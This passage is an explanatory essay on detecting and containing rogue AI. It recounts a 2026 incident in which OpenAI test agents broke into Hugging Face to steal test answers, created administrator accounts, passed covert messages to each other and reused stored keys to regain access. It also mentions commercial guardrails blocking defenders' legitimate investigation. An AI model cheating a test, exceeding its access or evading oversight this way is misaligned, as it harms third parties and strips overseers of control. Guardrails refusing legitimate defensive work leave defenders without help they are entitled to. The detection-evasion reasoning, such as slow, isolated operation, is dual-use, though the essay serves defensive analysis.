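It is more hopeful about requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass a control. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of four guards, its chance of persuading all four is 0.16 percent, provided their judgments are independent. If the same argument would persuade either all of them or none, the AI's chance is still 20 percent.

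### What the search formulas imply

Suppose a rogue AI is running on one of ten million machines. Each AI hunter effectively checks 1,000 machines a day at random, and the rogue needs 100 days on average to do grave harm. The table shows the chance that the hunters stop it first, calculated with the earlier race formulas.

| AI hunters | It doesn't copy itself | It copies itself once a day | It doesn't copy itself, but a fifth of owners refuse to let hunters in |
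|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% |

If the rogue copies itself, a thousand hunters are far too few, because they take ten days on average to find each copy and each copy duplicates itself in one day. Ten thousand hunters find copies as fast as the rogue makes them, and usually eliminate them all while there are still only a few. More hunters can't solve the problem in the last column. Its figures assume that the rogue picks its hiding place at random, but a rogue that knew which owners had refused could avoid the hunters altogether.

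The least certain figure is the 1,000 machines a day, because a quiet rogue may leave little to notice. If a hunter has only a 1 percent chance of recognising the rogue when it checks the right machine, a thousand hunters are only as effective as ten, and their chance of stopping a rogue that doesn't copy itself falls from 91 to 9 percent. A rogue that has to buy computing time or break into many machines is easier to recognise.

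The most capable models also need expensive chips, so they can't run on most home computers. If only 100,000 machines could run the rogue, ten hunters would do as well as a thousand do in the table. But a smaller model might be dangerous enough, and nobody knows how small it could be.

### AI on both sides at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its database to get them.

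Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorts the company's security data to separate likely intrusions from everyday noise, and several signals that fit together revealed the intruder.

An invented example shows why combining signals helps. A company watches each of its 10,000 machines for five kinds of odd behaviour. On a given day, a harmless machine has a 1 percent chance of showing each kind, and a machine with an intruder has a 50 percent chance. An alarm triggered by any one kind catches 97 percent of intruders on the first day but also raises 490 false alarms. An alarm that requires at least three kinds on the same day has a 50 percent chance of catching an intruder each day and raises a false alarm about once every ten days. This assumes that the oddities on harmless machines are unrelated, but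 one faulty update might cause three at once.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Intruders this active give a detector many chances to catch them. An intruder who took one step a week would rarely set off an alarm that needs three signals on the same day.

After detecting the break-in, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its record of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. A person who spent one minute on each event would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, so a large saving is plausible. But the hours-instead-of-days figure is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure omits how many false alarms the detection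 system normally raises.

Other claims about AI detection come from tests on the same incident after the fact. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes running an AI reviewer over records of some of the agents' work and finding that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. Elastic, which sells security software, points out that its rules already watch for the types of behaviour involved. Neither result shows how many harmless actions each tool would flag in daily use, where false alarms could far outnumber real ones, as they did in the example of testing a whole population for attackers.

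Attackers are easier to score than defenders, because an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI cites an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex, multi-step attacks. The July break-in suggests these skills carry over to real systems. The Hugging Face response is good evidence that AI can speed up an investigation, but it is only one case, and a company that missed an intruder would have had nothing to publish.

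### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI had some advantages over every other defender because it owned the agents and could see what they had been doing. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 16 | Hugging Face, which has contained the intrusion, announces it without knowing whose AI was responsible |
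| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reports unusual activity by its agents |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 23 | OpenAI has shut down all known work involving the internal family of models |
| 29 | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

Agents set off the alarm on 19 July, ten days after the first recovered action, by attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the break-in emerged more than two months before it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

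The two companies made the link by matching evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and keys) among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had shared the account's name with other companies on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for the account four days earlier, though wider sharing might also have warned a human attacker.

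The agents were inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days and obtained the test answers before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and data on its site. But their aim was narrow, and a rogue that wanted to destroy data might have had time to do it.

Removing the agents was also more complicated than finding them. Investigators disabled 311 storage areas in OpenAI's systems that the agents had used to leave each other messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. If defenders delete a rogue agent but leave its keys and notes, the next one may work faster.

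The case also shows why a victim should be careful about counterattacking. The agents had stored data in one outside customer's account and sent traffic through another's, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI it was fighting. A private operator with permission to attack the servers involved could have shut down innocent customers without stopping the agents.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

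A government that faced a deadly attack of this kind would have to decide whom to fight. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 current or former government officials and the rest analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers.

In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

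Before they learned this, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

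It would be very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. Waiting is also dangerous. If the agents doubled in number every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week spent establishing that China was innocent.

The players wanted to take some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They were unsure which systems they could shut down and what harm that would do. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they favoured more aggressive responses. Players in the earlier war game about hacked nuclear weapons did not clearly lean towards preemption.

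Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. This is weak evidence about whether defenders could hunt one down, because RAND had written the spread into the scenario. The exercise is better evidence about which questions officials would ask first. In the second half, the organisers also told the players who was responsible, but real advisers would have to judge intelligence that could be wrong, as it was over Iraq.

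### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer (2025), in another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice once a rogue AI threatened a global catastrophe. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions, buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to cut the internet, which has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables in use or planned, but data could still travel by other routes.

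Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools against the rogue. Tools he calls digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue needs. An off switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue might find it and use it.

Hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue on each machine and delete it. Vermeer thinks such an AI would have to break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. He suspects a system might not be able to do all three, because the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it too weak to win.

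Hunter/killer AI would have a major advantage over a rogue because it could use whole data centres, while the rogue might have to steal computing power from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. This is the strongest concrete version of the argument that many defenders could beat one rogue. Vermeer thinks the advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunters if an AI's ability depends on its computing power, but he calls such tools highly speculative and warns that they might escape control themselves. He still rates AI tools as more likely to work than his other options, and concludes that preventing the crisis matters most.

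Vermeer's study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. OpenAI used mostly local measures in July, when it blocked connections and rebuilt machines. Vermeer's pessimism therefore applies to a rogue that has already spread around the world. Defenders have a much better chance if they catch it while it still depends on a few machines they can reach.

### Hunters that hit the wrong target

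Hunters that delete what they find can do much more harm than hunters that only report it. Suppose a rogue is running on 100 computers, and hunters search a billion machines and wrongly flag one in a million. They would wipe about ten harmless machines for every infected one.

A government might accept this in an emergency if the errors fell at random. But if all the hunters run the same model, they will make the same mistake about the same program, which could be one that thousands of hospitals use. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software had deep access to those machines, as an AI hunter would.

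Hunters may also mistake each other for the rogue, since another country's hunter would also break into machines and resist removal. Schelling's two watchmen in a dark building faced the same problem. If 20 governments and companies each released hunters, 190 pairs could clash. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of fighting in a year, the chance of at least one fight that year would be 85 percent. Hunters could carry a digital signature to identify themselves, but a rogue that stole a signing key could pass as one of them.

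Asking a person to approve each deletion would prevent many of these errors but would slow the hunt. If approval takes eight hours and the rogue copies itself every four, each copy will make two more on average before anyone removes it, and the hunters will lose no matter how many there are. As a compromise, hunters could disconnect a suspicious machine immediately and let its owner decide whether to wipe it. Disconnecting an office computer for an hour does little harm, so the decision rule permits it on weak evidence. This compromise would work poorly for a hospital ventilator or a power station.

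### Early access for defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models hosted by their makers. The models' guardrails, the filters that refuse dangerous requests, blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. This also kept the credentials inside its own network. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, though attackers can download the same models.

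OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme tries to solve this problem by letting approved defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the break-in. Giving defenders access before attackers have an equally good model could help even more. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious, previously unknown flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. A 60-day head start would leave 25 flaws for attackers to find.

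The head start may help less in practice, because owners have to install the repairs. The intruders at the Littleton utility entered through a flaw that had been public for a year. Small organisations like the utility are also the least likely to apply for special access or to have staff who can use it. Admitting more organisations would help them, but the model's hacking capabilities could leak from any new member.

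Early access gives no protection against a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The more capable of the models behind the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no outside defender could have practised against it. Other companies would have to rely on ordinary defenses and a quick warning from the developer.

### What would tip the balance

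The hunters' chances depend on several facts about the rogue, its surroundings and the hunters themselves.

| Question | Better for the hunters | Better for the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Where can it run? | Only in large data centres | On ordinary computers |
| What must it do before it can cause grave harm? | Take many visible steps | Take one step, or use a weapon it already has |
| Does finding one copy lead to the others? | Yes, because they share accounts and messages | No, because each works alone |
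| Who can search the machines? | Owners agreed on access beforehand | Some owners or countries refuse |
| How similar are the hunters? | They come from several makers and use different methods | They all run the same model |

Governments can influence some of these conditions before any crisis. Tracking high-end chips would show where a large model could run. Agreements between countries could settle who may search a data centre and how quickly. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences would force a rogue to take more steps to make a biological weapon, even if nobody had found the rogue yet.

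The July incident provides some evidence on the third question. The agents' shared accounts and messages made them more effective but also let investigators connect their activity, much as a captured phone leads soldiers to the rest of a network. A rogue whose copies never contacted each other would be harder to trace, but the copies could not share discoveries or divide up the work.

The argument that many hunters could catch one rogue assumes that the defenders' AI systems will keep working for them. If the hunters are similar, that assumption could fail for all of them at once. OpenAI concluded that messages from other agents had helped lead its models away from their assigned goal. If a rogue has a 10 percent chance of finding a message that turns a particular model against its owners, and a thousand hunters all run that model, the rogue has a 10 percent chance of being able to turn them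 all. If the hunters are split evenly among five unrelated models, that chance falls to one in 100,000, though there is a 41 percent chance that the rogue can turn at least a fifth of them.
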